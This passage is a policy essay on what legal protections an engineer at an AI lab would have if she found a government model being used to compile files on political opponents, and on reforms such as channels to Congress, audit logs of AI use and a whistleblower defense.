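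On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would. The exclusion stands until a court or the department changes the decision. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's report on the California hearing, described language in a defense bill that would forbid applying such a label to a US company that declines contract terms.

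In its memo, the department faulted Anthropic because the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a contractor, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Managers who know this may hesitate to ask a customer about something an engineer has noticed.

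The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to how labs train their models. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, but the majority treated Anthropic's power to shape Claude through training as part of the risk. If a lab trained a model to refuse to compile files on dissidents, officials could argue that the lab was denying them a function. They would also say they wanted only lawful uses, but their own lawyers might decide in secret what was lawful.

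Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities in support of Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They could lawfully speak about the dispute because the two sides had argued in public over contract terms. An engineer who knew that an agency was already carrying out the surveillance could not lawfully have disclosed it.

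### An engineer finds a list of opponents

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance is repairing a model that an agency runs on a classified network. The error logs contain instructions for the model to compile files on opposition organizers, journalists and campaign donors, rank these people by influence and predict where they will travel. The agency has classified the whole program.

The engineer may not be sure this is illegal. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but its exceptions include authorized law enforcement, and officials might say they were investigating foreign influence. She does not have to know whether it is illegal before reporting it, because the main federal whistleblower laws also cover abuse of authority.

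However the government organizes the work, an insider risks up to ten years in prison under section 793 of the Espionage Act if she tells a reporter, a nonprofit, an uncleared lawyer or an uncleared manager what she saw. Taking the logs home would be a separate crime. If the files draw on intercepted messages, prosecutors could also charge her under section 798, and she could not argue that officials had classified the program improperly. At trial she could dispute how closely the government had held the information, but the jury would probably not hear that she wanted to protect the people on the list.

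Who may lawfully receive her report, and whether she keeps her job, depend on who runs the project.

An insider's protection at a private lab with classified contracts depends on the customer. If the customer is an Army office, she can go to the Defense Department's inspector general or to a congressional committee whose staff have access to the program. If the lab fires her for reporting, the defense contractors' law lets her sue the company before a jury. That law does not apply if the customer is the NSA. She can still go to an inspector general and use the urgent-concern procedure to reach the intelligence committees, but if she is fired, a review panel can only recommend a remedy. Under either contract, she can tell a company manager who is cleared for the program, and the company can threaten to stop the work. California law also protects her if she refuses to take part in unlawful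 activity.

If the project is at an Energy Department laboratory that the government owns and a contractor runs, the classified-disclosure program may let an insider take the evidence to a member of the responsible congressional committee, though its rules may not cover AI work. The logs would clearly be government property, which would strengthen a theft charge if she took them. She might also lose California's protections if the lab is on federal land. Her managers could still object to the surveillance, but they would depend on the government for nearly all their income.

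If the government takes over the lab and the insider becomes a federal employee outside the intelligence agencies, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers her reports to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. She could take the logs directly to Congress only if they revealed no intelligence sources or methods. The president has dismissed a Special Counsel and members of the board that would hear her case. California's employment law would no longer protect her, and no independent company would be left to refuse the work.

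| Who runs the project | Who may hear her classified evidence | Main crimes if she goes public | Protection if she loses her job over a lawful report | What a court would hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab, Army contract | Defense Department inspector general; committees with access | Section 793; section 798 if intercepts are involved | Can seek reinstatement and sue the company | A jury could hear her claim unless the state-secrets privilege ends it |
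| Private lab, NSA contract | Inspectors general; intelligence committees through a set procedure | Sections 793 and 798 | Agency review, then a panel that can only recommend | No federal retaliation suit; possibly a state claim |
| Energy Department lab run by a contractor | Inspector general, FBI and members of the overseeing committee, if the program covers AI | The same, with a stronger theft charge for taking files | Energy Department remedies, or the civilian contractors' law | Possibly a jury, under the civilian contractors' law |
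| Government takeover, staff become federal employees | Inspector general and Special Counsel; Congress in limited cases | The same, with a stronger theft charge for taking files | Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board | An appeals court could review the board's decision, but not the reasons for revoking her clearance |

If the program were unclassified, a federal employee could usually tell a reporter about the misuse and keep her job protection, but a private lab's employee could not.

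The people on the list probably could not bring the matter to court without an insider's help. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to an NSA surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency was certain to intercept their messages. Later that year, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over phone records. Verizon customers could then show that the NSA had their records. Some of them sued, and in 2015 a court ruled that Congress had never authorized the collection.

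### Which reforms would help her?

Congress could let any cleared worker, whoever employs her, take classified evidence of lawbreaking or abuse of authority directly to the committee that oversees the program. The Energy Department's whistleblower program already works roughly this way. The strongest objection is that lawmakers can reveal secrets in Congress without fear of prosecution. A member who wanted to embarrass the president might describe how the agency collects its data in a speech that foreign spies could learn from. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the report at first to a few cleared staff. They would need to come from both parties, because a chair from the president's party would have little reason to investigate the tracking of its opponents.

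This reform would do little harm if the engineer were wrong. For example, the names might belong to people the FBI was protecting from threats, and a cleared investigator could find that out before the public heard an accusation. Congress could also adopt the reform quickly by extending an existing program instead of creating an agency.

**An independent cleared body.** Congress could give investigators standing access to every government AI project, so that the engineer would not have to ask her managers who was cleared to hear her concerns. If the investigators worked in the executive branch, their leaders could be fired as quickly as the inspectors general were in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) might be a better place for them, because the president cannot dismiss its head on his own. However, Congress can remove the head of GAO, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher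 v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove. GAO investigators could therefore report the surveillance but could not order the agency to stop, and they would depend on the agency for complete records.

If overseers could read automatic logs of how AI systems are used, an engineer would have less need to copy anything. She could tell an inspector general which system and dates to examine, and the inspector general could check her account against the logs. Claude Gov's monitoring software already scores prompts for risk, so part of the technology exists, but overseers outside the department would need access to the results.

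The main danger is that a complete log of what agencies ask their models would be extremely valuable to foreign spies, because it could reveal intelligence targets, military plans and working cyberattacks. It would be safer to keep the full log on the agency's own classified network, in a form that officials could not alter, and send overseers only risk scores and a general description of each use. Overseers could ask to see particular entries. Officials could still evade the system by running a model without logging, so the rule would have to cover every model they use. The rule should also be set by statute, because after the Anthropic dispute, a supplier that demanded logging as a contract term might lose the contract.

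Congress could create a defense that lets a defendant avoid conviction if a court finds that officials committed a serious crime and that she revealed no more than was necessary to expose it. She would have to use an official channel first, unless the people who controlled it were involved in the crime. The defense would not cover model weights, working cyberattacks or collection methods. This is narrower than Benkler's proposal, which would also protect people who were reasonably mistaken.

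The strongest argument against even this version is that insiders can be mistaken. The engineer has seen one set of logs. If she gives the list to a newspaper and it turns out to be part of a lawful investigation of foreign agents, the agents will learn that the government is watching them. Requiring an actual crime would not stop insiders who were confident but wrong. It would also exclude tracking that was abusive but legal, perhaps because officials had bought the data from commercial brokers. Amodei's warning about gaps in surveillance law suggests that such cases could be common.

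Logs and access to Congress should come first, because they can expose abuses without making secrets public. If the president's allies controlled the committees and the inspectors general, these measures would be much less useful, and the legal defense for insiders who go public could matter a great deal. But the defense would protect an insider only while judges were independent enough to acquit her. Congress would also have to pass it well before anyone tried to seize power, even though it would seem least necessary then.
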